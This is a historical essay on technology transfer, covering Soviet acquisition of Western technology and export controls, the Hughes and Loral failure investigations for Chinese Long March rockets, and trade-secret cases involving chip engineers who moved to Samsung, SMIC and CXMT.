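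The CIA expected tighter export controls to push Soviet collectors into universities. It also predicted, in the April 1982 paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, that a shortage of hard currency and tighter restrictions on scientific visitors would make Moscow rely more on espionage and other illegal methods. Both forecasts make sense if Moscow used every available channel, but they do not show officials which control would do the most good.

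The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) supports the second forecast. It reports that the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology arranged official agreements to get access to new Western technology, and asked the intelligence services to obtain in secret what it could not get openly or legally. The same buyer therefore sought the same technology through a formal channel first and another channel afterwards. But the second channel was covert acquisition, not the private contacts that the familiar view is about.

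There is also a little evidence on the first forecast. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public report with much more detail than the CIA had released, found that the number of American academic centres on Soviet target lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. But Soviet demand for Western technology was growing anyway, with total requests rising by about 15% a year. The longer list of universities fits the agencies' prediction, though it does not show that export controls caused the change or that the collectors got what they wanted.

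### The case for restriction

People who wanted fewer Soviet visitors thought the Corson panel had asked for the wrong kind of proof. Their best-known example was Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute that trained weapons specialists. In 1976 and 1977 he studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan. These weapons spread a cloud of fuel and then detonate it. His professor consulted for the US Navy on them.

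The CIA cited such a case without naming the visitor and wrote that he had "almost certainly" gone home to work on related weapons. The Heritage paper dropped the qualification and said that Gubin had done so. It added two other cases. Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, from a shipbuilding institute in Leningrad, went to Michigan to study craft that skim just above the surface on a cushion of air, which had interested the Soviet military for some time. Talis Bachman, an Estonian psychologist, studied the interaction of people and machines at Vanderbilt University, a field useful for designing cockpit displays.

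These examples show that visitors had access to subjects with military uses, but not that any visitor took home a design or that a Soviet weapon improved as a result. The paper's broader argument is stronger because it does not depend on finding such a case. Soviet theoretical science was good, but Soviet industry had trouble turning theory into hardware. Arthur Alexander, an analyst at RAND, had written that passing on know-how takes personal contact and often a dedicated effort by both sides. A visitor working among American scientists could also learn which lines of research looked promising and which people were worth watching. That could spare Soviet planners from guessing from an enormous published literature and help the intelligence services choose targets.

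The Soviet authorities could do this without sending anyone from a weapons bureau. According to the Heritage paper, they usually sent university or academy scientists in their thirties and early forties with no apparent military background. Americans on long visits to the Soviet Union typically studied Soviet politics, history or languages. Under a 1983 Soviet law, anyone who passed professional information to a foreigner without permission faced up to eight years of hard labour, so Soviet scientists had good reason to listen more than they talked.

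Inman himself said in 1983 that the exchanges also helped American intelligence services and diplomats find specialists with first-hand knowledge of Soviet society. The Heritage paper acknowledged this and did not propose ending the exchanges. It called for a security assessment of every new scientific programme, and for the number of Soviet scientists to depend on how many American specialists could work freely in the Soviet Union.

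### The Farewell papers

Both sides of this argument had been short of evidence about what the Soviet government thought it was getting. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West detailed information on how Moscow planned, organised and paid for its acquisition of technology. A second academy panel used this information in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 study of export controls.

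Weapons designers in 12 industrial ministries asked for particular Western documents or machines. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, turned the requests into a list of requirements and assigned them to collectors. The commission had about half a billion roubles a year to spend. One entry on the list allowed more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle. Many entries named the company that had the item, and some named a person.

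From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, which the 1987 panel put at half the total. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that they met about a third of the requirements each year. The two figures may be compatible if unmet requirements stayed on the list from one year to the next. Soviet planners expected to meet more than 5,000 requirements in the next five years.

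The defence report also divides the results by the organisation that did the collecting. Organisations sometimes shared credit for one requirement, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Collector | Share of all requirements met | Share of the acquisitions Soviet officials judged most significant |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, military intelligence and their East European partners | 60–70% | About 90% |
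| Academy of Sciences and two state committees | About 20% | About 5% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | About 15% | About 9% |

The top row shows the share that intelligence officers collected by any means. Besides stealing material, they bought documents, read databases and went to conferences. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the programme obtained each year were unclassified.

The conferences are the most relevant evidence on informal channels. Soviet planners had identified at least 35 scientific and technical meetings as possible sources. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet officials rated some of the information from these meetings among the most significant they had received. At an international radar conference, for example, Soviet military intelligence obtained circuit designs that helped with satellite radars. The table attributes this to an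 intelligence service, although the designs came from a meeting of engineers. The Corson panel had found no open scientific communication among the well-documented cases of significant loss, and this later evidence weakens its conclusion.

Even so, the gains from conferences look small compared with the total. By Soviet estimates, information from the leading conferences saved about 100 person-years of research. Western technology of all kinds saved just two ministries more than 100,000 person-years between 1976 and 1980.

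The table may also understate the academic share. The Academy of Sciences and the two state committees accounted for about a fifth of the requirements met but only a twentieth of the most significant acquisitions, which fits Inman's "small percentage". But Soviet intelligence services also used scientists on exchange visits, and the table may count what those scientists obtained under the intelligence services.

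### How much of it was under control?

The 1987 panel reported a Soviet estimate that about 70% of the items acquired were subject to Western export controls. The panel added that the share seemed much the same in 1981–85, after controls had become stricter. This seems to be strong evidence that the controls were failing.

The defence report gives a similar percentage, but only for the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant, a class that accounted for just 5 to 10% of the requirements met. The percentage also includes anything under some form of government control, such as classified documents, which export licences do not stop people from photographing.

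Among the documents as a whole, by contrast, only 10 to 20% of the unclassified ones were under any corporate, export or other government restriction. Roughly three-quarters of all the documents were therefore uncontrolled and available to anyone who wanted them.

The claim that the share hardly changed is also hard to use, because the Office of the Secretary of Defense gives only one percentage in its summary for the two five-year periods combined. Even separate figures would be ambiguous, since a larger share of the same purchases would count as controlled if governments added items to the control list.

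Soviet officials also had reasons to exaggerate. The ministries that asked for Western technology judged how useful it had been, and the collectors' reputations depended on their verdict. The 1987 panel warned that officials might have inflated their successes in the papers when reporting to superiors. The defence analysts acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate, but thought the savings figures were if anything too low because they left out capital costs.

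American officials also sometimes chose striking numbers. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented the findings in September 1985, he said that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". According to his breakdown, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), 5,000 Soviet projects benefited from Western technology each year. It eliminated or shortened stages of research in 27% of them, changed the direction of 2% and started another 5%. In the remaining 66% it raised the "technical level", which could mean either a large or a small improvement. The Pentagon also commissioned a study of the cost to the West, but the 1987 panel found its methods and conclusions unconvincing.

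### The neighbour from Illinois and the 75 companies

The 1987 panel distinguished espionage from diversion, two illegal routes that public discussion often treated as one. Espionage means obtaining classified information about military systems. Diversion means sending unclassified goods to a buyer who is not allowed to have them, by smuggling, false paperwork or re-export through other countries.

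William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, became a spy after befriending a neighbour who shared his interest in sport. Their families became friends too. The neighbour was a Polish intelligence officer working under cover as vice-president of a Polish-owned machinery company incorporated in Illinois. Bell, who was short of money, first showed him a classified document to prove his credentials, then passed him more than 20 secret reports over about three years for $110,000. Defence analysts thought this had advanced Soviet technology by about five years.

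Bell and the intelligence officer were neighbours, and their friendship helped the officer find and recruit him as a source. But nothing suggests that Bell gave away secrets in casual conversation. The reports reached Moscow because the officer paid for them. A rule against private contact with foreigners might have exposed the recruitment early, but it would also have applied to a great many harmless friendships.

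Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best-known diverter. According to the National Academies, he had been involved in illegal technology deals for the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s, and at one point he reportedly had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he used such companies to supply the Soviet Union with advanced computers and chip-making equipment worth many millions of dollars.

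His most famous deal involved seven large VAX computers, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soviet Union wanted them to design chips. Mueller's companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States, and he then arranged to send them on. Swedish and West German authorities discovered the scheme in late 1983 and seized much of the equipment, but some had already reached the Soviet Union.

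The purchases looked like ordinary trade, with a seller, a buyer and a set of export papers. A licensing officer could inspect all three and still not know who would end up with the computer. The records that formal channels leave are useful only if someone can check that the named customer is real and is keeping the goods.

Customs officers were badly placed to catch diverted goods. They were few, the volume of trade was large, and they needed specialist knowledge to recognise a mislabelled machine. Without strong evidence, they were reluctant to open goods that had entered one of the customs-free zones most countries maintained. Many diversions took place entirely outside the United States, often with goods from other countries. The panel thought businesspeople were more likely to notice a new company that did not fit its market, but found that governments had rarely asked them to look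 out for one.

Senior Western intelligence officials told the panel that espionage contributed most to Soviet military strength, followed by diversion and then the purchase of uncontrolled technology. They did not rank scientific exchange among the main channels. The panel pointed out that export controls do little against espionage, so evidence of successful spying could not justify stricter controls on ordinary dual-use goods.

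### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

After all this effort, the 1987 panel judged that the Soviet Union was still about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and did not seem to be catching up. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought instead that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every important area, particularly microelectronics, but it also expected Soviet dependence on Western innovation to continue.

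Much of what the collectors obtained never reached a project. Soviet designers used about half of the more than 30,000 pieces of hardware acquired in 1976–80, and about a fifth of the 400,000 documents. The rest may have arrived late, duplicated other material or gone to the wrong place. Soviet institutes kept secrets from one another as well as from the West, which made it hard to get a useful document to everyone who needed it.

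Factory managers had little reason to try new methods. The state judged them on annual production quotas, which they could miss if they installed an unfamiliar process. New ideas also needed approval from several levels of management. Military projects did better because they got priority for money, equipment and people, and deployed Soviet weapons were often as modern as Western ones. That comparison slightly overstates Soviet industry's abilities, since Western weapons frequently used older technology than the civilian market did.

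Copying also had limits. Soviet engineers made a close copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and even kept the American number in its name. But a later chip might have hundreds of thousands of connections, and to reproduce it they would have to trace each one, understand how the parts worked together, and master the manufacturing steps. A Soviet plant with a few stolen samples had much less to work with than an American company duplicating its own product in a foreign factory. The panel noted that American companies took considerable time to do this even with the original equipment and every detail of the process.

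By the time a copy was in production, the original was often out of date. The panel suspected that relying on older Western designs, especially in computing, had helped keep the Soviet Union behind and might even have widened the gap. This is plausible, though nobody could observe how Soviet computing would have developed without the copying.

Keystone equipment was again an exception. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding the small, precise ball bearings that missile guidance systems need. The CIA thought a few of these machines were enough to supply all of the country's missile designers. It also thought Soviet industry could probably have made the bearings on its own machines by throwing away an unusually large number of defective bearings, so the purchase mainly saved time. Similar but slower machines were on sale in several other countries.

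The lag of 5 to 10 years could have resulted from the controls, the Soviet economy's own failings or both, so it does not prove that the controls worked. The panel attributed much of the lag to the Soviet system and thought that more Western technology was unlikely to close the gap while the West kept innovating quickly. It still believed in well-designed export controls, but it could not yet assess what the changes of the previous few years had achieved.

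### Directive 189

In September 1985, the same month as Weinberger's presentation, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. Its policy on university research largely followed the Corson panel, which had favoured "security by accomplishment" over "security by secrecy". The results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of information from federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government was to classify that information.

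The directive's definition of fundamental research covers basic science and publishable applied work but excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Bucy's group would have wanted the line drawn in roughly the same place. The directive does less to address the tacit knowledge that visitors pick up in the laboratory.

A presidential directive normally stays in force until a later president withdraws or replaces it. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed that Directive 189 still applied, and it has probably never been repealed. The exemption for fundamental research in the export rules follows the same principle as the directive.

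More recent measures put conditions on the people and institutions doing the research rather than on the publication of results. According to the White House's *President Trump Takes Bold Action to Strengthen the Security and Integrity* (2021), a presidential memorandum of January 2021 strengthened the rules on what influential researchers with federal funding must disclose about conflicts of interest and outside commitments. The Association of American Universities also lists a provision in the defence act for 2025 that bars Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed entities. A university could still publish the results of such joint research, but could lose its Pentagon funding for taking part.

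## American satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American companies launched commercial satellites on China's Long March rockets with their government's approval. Three of these launches failed between December 1992 and February 1996, and after each one the satellite makers' engineers told their Chinese counterparts what they thought had gone wrong. In doing so, they gave advice about rocket design that their licences did not allow.

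Most of the public evidence comes from the Cox Committee, a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox that began work in 1998. It questioned the companies' staff, and it published licences, internal memos and government assessments of the damage.

Chinese launches were cheap. Intelsat, the international satellite cooperative, chose them partly for their price and partly for what the committee's report calls "politics". Hughes, a Californian satellite maker, also worried about depending too heavily on the European launch company Arianespace, according to an insurance underwriter at the time.

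### What the licences allowed

China was not supposed to keep or examine the satellites, so the American maker shipped each one to the launch site at Xichang and guarded it until launch. Advice about the rockets was a more serious concern, because space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology. The US munitions list included rockets and their parts, and helping a foreigner design, repair or modify them was a "defense service" that required a State Department licence.

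Even advice drawn entirely from published information can be a defence service. State Department officials gave the House Select Committee the example of an encyclopaedia article, which can be given to a foreigner without a licence. But an experienced engineer who shares the article during a technical discussion may be using it to steer the discussion, and so passing on some of his expertise.

Hughes's 1991 licence for the Optus B2 satellite required the company to follow its technology control plan, a written set of rules for protecting controlled information. Hughes also needed separate State Department approval before giving the Chinese any technical help that might improve a Long March rocket or a missile.

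The Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office, sent monitors to oversee the launches and technical meetings. Their handbook warned that technology transfer was most likely after a crash, when both sides wanted explanations and asked technical questions.

The satellite makers were responsible for physical security and often hired private guards. The House Select Committee's *Launch Site Security in the PRC* (1999) describes a man who obtained a site badge using a business card that gave his title as "intelligence officer". The chapter also criticizes the shortage of monitors and the temporary postings that fragmented their work.

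These lapses do not show that anything leaked. The Chinese government's rebuttal, reproduced in FAS's *A Story With a Beginning, But No End* (1999), quotes the committee as admitting it had "found no witness to confirm" a transfer. But in its overview, as excerpted by the Acronym Institute, the committee argues that it would be surprising if China had not exploited the lapses. The evidence on the failure investigations is much better.

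### Optus B2 and the monitor's signature

Optus B2 exploded about 48 seconds after lift-off on December 21, 1992. Hughes assigned 27 people to the investigation, and they spent more than 20 days in meetings with the Chinese. Monitors attended the meetings in China.

By January 1993 Hughes's chief technologist, Al Wittmann, was sure that the fairing, the shell that covers the satellite at the top of the rocket, had failed. He thought it had collapsed and crushed the satellite. Since the fairing is part of the rocket, Hughes needed a licence to discuss how to improve it. In April the company's Washington office passed on an informal warning from the State Department that it would almost certainly refuse a licence if there was even a slight chance that the information could help Chinese missiles. A slide prepared for senior managers that month said that Hughes was unlikely to get one.

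Hughes did not apply. Two of its investigators reduced Wittmann's analysis to a few slides and submitted them to a monitor, Lieutenant Colonel Allen Coates. His signature approving the slides' release appears on a fax sheet dated June 25, 1993. Coates told the House Select Committee that he did not remember approving them and doubted that he would have. The file in which he said he kept his approvals was not among the papers his office gave the committee. In any case, he had no authority to extend a State Department licence.

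The slides suggested adding a bracket to stop the two halves of the fairing from overlapping, and strengthening the rivets along the join. The Chinese were reluctant to do this because changing the fairing would imply that their rocket had caused the failure. In May both sides had signed minutes in which each accepted that the other had found no flaw in its own product. Before the replacement satellite flew successfully in August 1994, the Chinese added rivets but did not make the structural changes Hughes's engineers had recommended.

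Absorptive capacity here depended on willingness as well as skill. China's rocket engineers knew how to strengthen a fairing but were unwilling to admit that theirs was weak.

### Apstar 2

On January 26, 1995, another Long March 2E rocket exploded about 50 seconds into its flight. It was carrying Apstar 2, which Hughes had built for a Chinese-controlled company in Hong Kong. By then the Commerce Department had taken over part of the licensing of commercial satellites, and its licence for Apstar 2 did not require monitors. The State Department still controlled any information that could improve the rocket.

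Hughes staff discussed this division with two Commerce officials on March 3. According to Hughes's export coordinator, everyone agreed that data of this kind needed a State Department licence. On April 28 the coordinator and two colleagues took charts of the fairing's weaknesses to one of the officials, Gene Christiansen. Christiansen said they could give the charts to the Chinese, and in August he cleared the full investigation reports. He did not consult the State or Defense Department. He later told the committee that he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite, and that his approval had been a mistake.

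The export coordinator said that Hughes had relied on Christiansen's decision. In his view, the charts described deficiencies without proposing improvements. But an engineer who knows exactly where a structure is weak has much of the information he needs to fix it.

The two sides also worked together on coupled loads analysis, which predicts how a rocket and its satellite will shake each other during flight. Engineers represent each as a grid of points in a mathematical model, join the two models and calculate the stresses. If they underestimate the loads, they may build the fairing too weak. Hughes sent a team to Beijing to go through the method with engineers from the academy that designed the rocket. It also compared Chinese results with figures for the European Ariane and American Atlas rockets.

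A CIA analyst who visited Hughes in July recalled an engineer there telling him that people had "rolled up their sleeves" and exchanged information freely, despite the limits in the export licence.

According to the Chinese rebuttal, reproduced by FAS (1999), coupled loads analysis is a common method in international launches, and a simplified mathematical model does not reveal the satellite's real structure. This is a good answer to the charge that China stole the satellite's design, but not to the charge that Chinese engineers learned to calculate loads on their own rocket.

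The teaching was active in the Bucy report's sense. Both sides brought their own calculations, argued over the differences and discussed what to do better next time. They met for an agreed investigation, but much of the exchange was unlicensed conversation.

The Chinese then strengthened the fairing, set tighter limits on launching in high winds and adjusted the rocket's steering to allow for wind. They successfully launched two more Long March 2Es in November and December 1995. These two successes are weak evidence that the changes worked, because the rocket had succeeded in three of its first five flights, and at that rate it would succeed twice in a row about 36% of the time.

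In its own December 1998 review, the State Department called the investigation a "tutorial" in areas where the Chinese programme was weak. Its reviewers could examine only the written exchanges. Defense Department analysts thought the two sides had probably also held detailed technical discussions that the papers did not record.

### Intelsat 708

The next failure involved Loral, another Californian satellite maker. On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B carrying Loral's Intelsat 708 satellite tipped over as it left the pad and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100.

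China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, blamed the failure on a broken wire in the rocket's guidance unit. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures, and they wanted outsiders to review this explanation before they would cover another launch. China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair a review panel. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz, along with retired experts from other organisations.

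The House Select Committee reconstructed what happened over the next few weeks:

- **April 10–11:** Lim telephoned from Beijing, and Loral's president approved his role. At a company security meeting, an outside member, Stephen Bryen, recommended showing any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it. Nobody was given the job of telling Lim.
- **April 22–24:** The panel met in Palo Alto, with Chinese engineers joining on the second day. Loral's technology control manager told the members present on the first day that they had no licence. He said that they could still ask questions and accept or reject the Chinese conclusions.
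- **April 30 – May 1:** The panel met in Beijing and toured the workshops where the Chinese assembled and tested guidance equipment. Some members commented on quality control.
- **May 7–10:** The panel's secretary, a Loral engineer, faxed China Great Wall a draft report and then the final version. Loral's export control manager said that he had told the secretary on May 10 not to send it out without State Department approval.
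- **May 14–15:** A Pentagon export analyst read about the report in the trade paper *Space News* and telephoned Loral. Officials told the company to stop.

Loral's licences to launch the satellite did not cover a failure investigation. Two newer licences for other satellites expressly ruled out discussing rocket failures, and Loral had reviewed both before the panel met. No government monitor attended the panel's meetings, although a licence would almost certainly have required one.

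The panel's technical contribution is easier to trace than Hughes's work on loads. The guidance unit contained several pivoting frames, and the Chinese believed that a wire in the inner frame had repeatedly broken and reconnected. The panel objected that Chinese tests could reproduce only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and that readings from the follow-up frame were flat when they should have oscillated. It thought that a single lasting break was a simpler explanation, and that the break might be somewhere other than the inner frame. It recommended testing the alternatives.

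Ten days after receiving the final report, China Great Wall stopped testing the inner frame and began testing the follow-up frame. A month later it had found the fault there, and it eventually traced the failure to deteriorated joints in a power amplifier.

In March the Chinese had listed a fault in the follow-up frame as one of four possible causes, but they had ruled it out by mid-April. The panel revived that possibility and explained why the Chinese theory did not fit the data. The Chinese then ran tests and found the faulty joints.

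Loral told the State Department that its staff had acted in good faith and that harm to American interests appeared minimal. Hughes concluded that its employees on the panel had made no unauthorised export. Loral later said that none of the announced improvements to the rocket resulted from its participation. But the Chinese announced 44 corrective actions in April 1997, and only two had clearly been on a list from before the panel met, though a year of further work would have lengthened that list anyway. The investigation's sudden switch from one frame to the other is stronger evidence that the panel influenced it.

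| | Optus B2 | Apstar 2 | Intelsat 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite maker | Hughes | Hughes | Loral |
| Department that licensed the launch | State | Commerce | State |
| Monitors during the investigation | Yes | No | No |
| Approval for the advice | Disputed signature from a monitor | Mistaken clearance from Commerce | None |
| Main subject of the advice | Fairing | Fairing and loads analysis | Guidance unit |

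### Did the advice reach Chinese missiles?

American agencies disagreed about whether the Intelsat panel's work had harmed national security. In June 1996 the CIA told the State Department that the panel's report disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how, but the CIA had considered only that report and only the risk to ballistic missiles. Two months later the Defense Department saw a potential for moderate harm to national security. In 1997 the Pentagon office that supplied the monitors went further and judged that the panel's work would probably make Chinese missiles more reliable.

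Officials who compared these assessments in 1998 thought China was unlikely to use the guidance unit in future intercontinental missiles. They worried more that the panel had shown Chinese engineers how Western companies diagnose a failure. Engineers can apply that method to other rockets and missiles, even if they never use that guidance unit again.

The House Select Committee noted that one of the Chinese engineers at the panel's meetings was vice-director of an institute that worked on control devices. Rocket and missile guidance designers in China shared their work, so he could have passed on what he learned. The inference is reasonable, but the committee did not identify any missile that changed as a result.

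The case about the fairing is weaker still. No Chinese ballistic missile in service used one. The House Select Committee wrote in one place that future land-based mobile missiles probably would not use a fairing, and in another that the next generation of Chinese intercontinental or submarine missiles probably would. American agencies agreed that Hughes's advice, if it helped at all, would improve a missile's reliability but not its range or accuracy.

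Criticism of the committee soon spread beyond the Chinese government. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published an assessment at Stanford University that included Lewis Franklin's critique of the missile and space allegations. Another chapter, on the committee's account of Chinese politics, was subtitled "Problems of Fact, Evidence, and Inference".

The evidence shows that Hughes and Loral gave unlicensed advice about Chinese rockets, and that the Chinese made changes that matched much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, reports that China later claimed 28 successful launches in a row. Both American advice and China's own testing and quality control may have contributed. More reliable rockets would also have helped China launch military satellites, whether or not the improvements reached its missile programme.

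### Penalties and new rules

The government settled the cases years later through civil penalties. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend another $6 million on complying with export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. Hughes had sold its satellite business to Boeing in 2000, and the two companies agreed in March 2003 to pay $32 million. The settlement covered 123 charges over Apstar 2, Intelsat 708 and other satellite matters, SpaceNews reported.

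The State Department (2003) had accused both companies of breaking the rules despite repeated warnings. Boeing (2003) replied that the events happened before it bought the business. Under the settlement, each company agreed to appoint an outsider to oversee its export compliance (Via Satellite, *Export Missteps Spur Reforms*, 2003).

In 1998, before the committee had finished its work, Congress voted to return the licensing of commercial satellites to the State Department, effective March 15, 1999. The committee unanimously approved its classified report that December and published a declassified version in May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The report concluded that companies could not be trusted to police themselves because they had conflicts of interest and gave security too little priority, according to CBS News. Contacts between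 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended after the report was published.

The new law ended the licensing split that had led Hughes to the Commerce Department. But advice about rockets had always needed a State Department licence, and Loral had gone ahead without one while the State Department was licensing its launch. The law mainly affected the satellites themselves, placing them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons, even when the buyer was an ally.

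The European company Thales Alenia Space offered an "ITAR-free" satellite, designed without American parts covered by the weapons rules, so customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket. American companies blamed the rules for lost orders, but their falling market share is a poor measure of the damage because demand for commercial satellites also slumped in the early 2000s and European competitors were improving anyway.

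Congress partly reversed the policy in a law signed in January 2013, which let the president take commercial satellites off the munitions list. Most returned to the Commerce Department's control in 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there remained.

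## Chip engineers who changed employers

The Hughes and Loral engineers who advised China's rocket makers kept their American jobs, but in the chip industry, engineers with valuable know-how have often gone to work for a rival. Governments control chipmaking machines more tightly than almost any other civilian goods. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. But an ASML engineer doesn't need an export licence to take a job in Shenzhen.

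### Why a machine is not a process

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeatedly coating it, printing a pattern, etching and cleaning. According to South Korean prosecutors, one Samsung recipe for memory chips has 620 steps. The seller of an etching machine can teach the buyer to run it, but the buyer still has to find the settings, materials and order of steps that work together.

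Small errors add up over so many steps. If a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each of 620 steps, and the steps are independent, the yield (the share of chips that work) will be only about 54%. At 99.99% per step, the yield will be 94%, while at 99% it will be almost zero. Two factories with identical machines can therefore have very different yields.

Different teams handle different steps, and a change that helps one team can spoil another's work. When Intel moved a process to a new factory, it therefore followed a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Its engineers copied everything that might affect the process, because they could not be sure which details mattered. Tacit knowledge is thus a problem even inside one company that has all the documents. A rival that wants such a process would do best to hire people from several teams, and preferably get the recipe as well.

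### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song spent nearly 20 years at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker. He helped develop its FinFET process, which builds transistors with upright fins to reduce current leakage. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for the top research job, according to AppleInsider.

Liang had agreed not to work for a competitor for a period after leaving, and he took a teaching post. DVHardware repeats an allegation that he taught students for three hours and spent the rest of his time educating Samsung employees. He then became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip design and contract manufacturing division.

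TSMC sued Liang but not Samsung. In May 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, "because of fears that TSMC's trade secrets were infringed", according to a magazine report reposted by the blog valueinvesting2. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, adds that he could not disclose information about TSMC's research staff, because Samsung might use it to recruit them.

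As far as published accounts show, the case rested on what Liang knew, not on stolen files. Patterson (2015) reported in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* that the secrets included TSMC's 28-nanometre process. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* reports that outside experts compared the two companies' manufacturing processes for the court. That headline goes further than the ban, because a court can restrain someone when a leak is likely without deciding how much the leak helped his new employer.

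Samsung was by then making FinFET chips for Apple. In January 2015, the brokerage CLSA had estimated that TSMC would lose more than $1 billion in business because it lagged in FinFET. Liang may well have sped up Samsung's work on FinFET, but Samsung also had a large research staff and had developed earlier processes in an alliance with IBM. The Supreme Court ruled with only four months of the ban left, too late to undo anything he had already taught.

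The ban did not cover other employers. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, mainland China's largest contract chipmaker, whose most advanced process at the time was 28 nanometres. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. Liang submitted a resignation letter in 2020 but did not leave. In the letter, he wrote that he and some 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. The analysis firm TechInsights later found SMIC chips of the 7-nanometre class in a bitcoin miner and, in 2023, in a Huawei phone.

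No court is known to have examined what knowledge or materials Liang took to SMIC. His letter was also a claim for credit during a boardroom dispute. But SMIC made these chips without EUV, and its sudden progress after years of delay suggests that an experienced leader can get far more out of the machines a company already has or can still buy.

### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

Courts have examined the case of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in much more detail. The company was founded in Hefei, China, in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Two former Samsung employees, surnamed Kim and Jeon, joined it that year. Kim ran the first phase of development, and Jeon oversaw spending on equipment.

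The prosecution says CXMT had a written plan, Project Hefei, to obtain Samsung's process recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, which relays Korean reporting on leaked court papers, says that CXMT first tried to make 18-nanometre chips by pooling what the engineers remembered, and turned to the recipe when that did not work well enough.

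A Samsung process engineer surnamed Park had allegedly copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages and carried them out of the building. Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025) explains that the group feared security systems would detect a phone or computer.

If the prosecutors are right, experienced people could not rebuild the process without the file. The 12 pages would also have been of little use to people who had never run a DRAM factory. CXMT recruited widely, and former team leaders responsible for eight key manufacturing processes are now on trial. CXMT seems to have needed both the informal channel of job moves and the covertly acquired recipe.

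According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*, Jeon testified that CXMT's then chief executive, David Wang, summoned Korean employees in late 2016 and demanded Samsung's recipes and equipment data. Wang allegedly threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. This account needs some caution, because Jeon had denied everything at the first trial and gained leniency partly by testifying in a related case.

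The main results in court by late 2026 were:

- **Kim:** The first court gave him seven years in February 2025, and an appeal court reduced this to six. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial in February 2026, in a decision that widened criminal liability for industrial espionage. In April Kim received six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won, about $135,000, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* and the Korean press.
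- **Jeon:** A court found in April 2026 that the leaked data was a "national core technology" and imposed seven years, as Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported. In October the Seoul High Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence to five years, because Jeon had not worked directly on chip development.
- **Park:** Interpol has issued a notice seeking the engineer who allegedly copied the recipe.
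- **Yang:** This former Samsung executive, who headed CXMT's second phase of development, is still on trial.

The courts have established that CXMT staff obtained and used Samsung's process, but not how many years this saved the company. Prosecutors argue that CXMT skipped much of the usual trial and error, according to TechSpot, and they put Samsung's lost sales in 2024 alone at about 5 trillion won. That estimate depends on what CXMT could have made without Samsung's process. CXMT said in 2019 that its technology started from openly acquired files of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It has also received government funding for years.

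CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9% of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its fifth-generation process is in mass production. But the company has no EUV machines and cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

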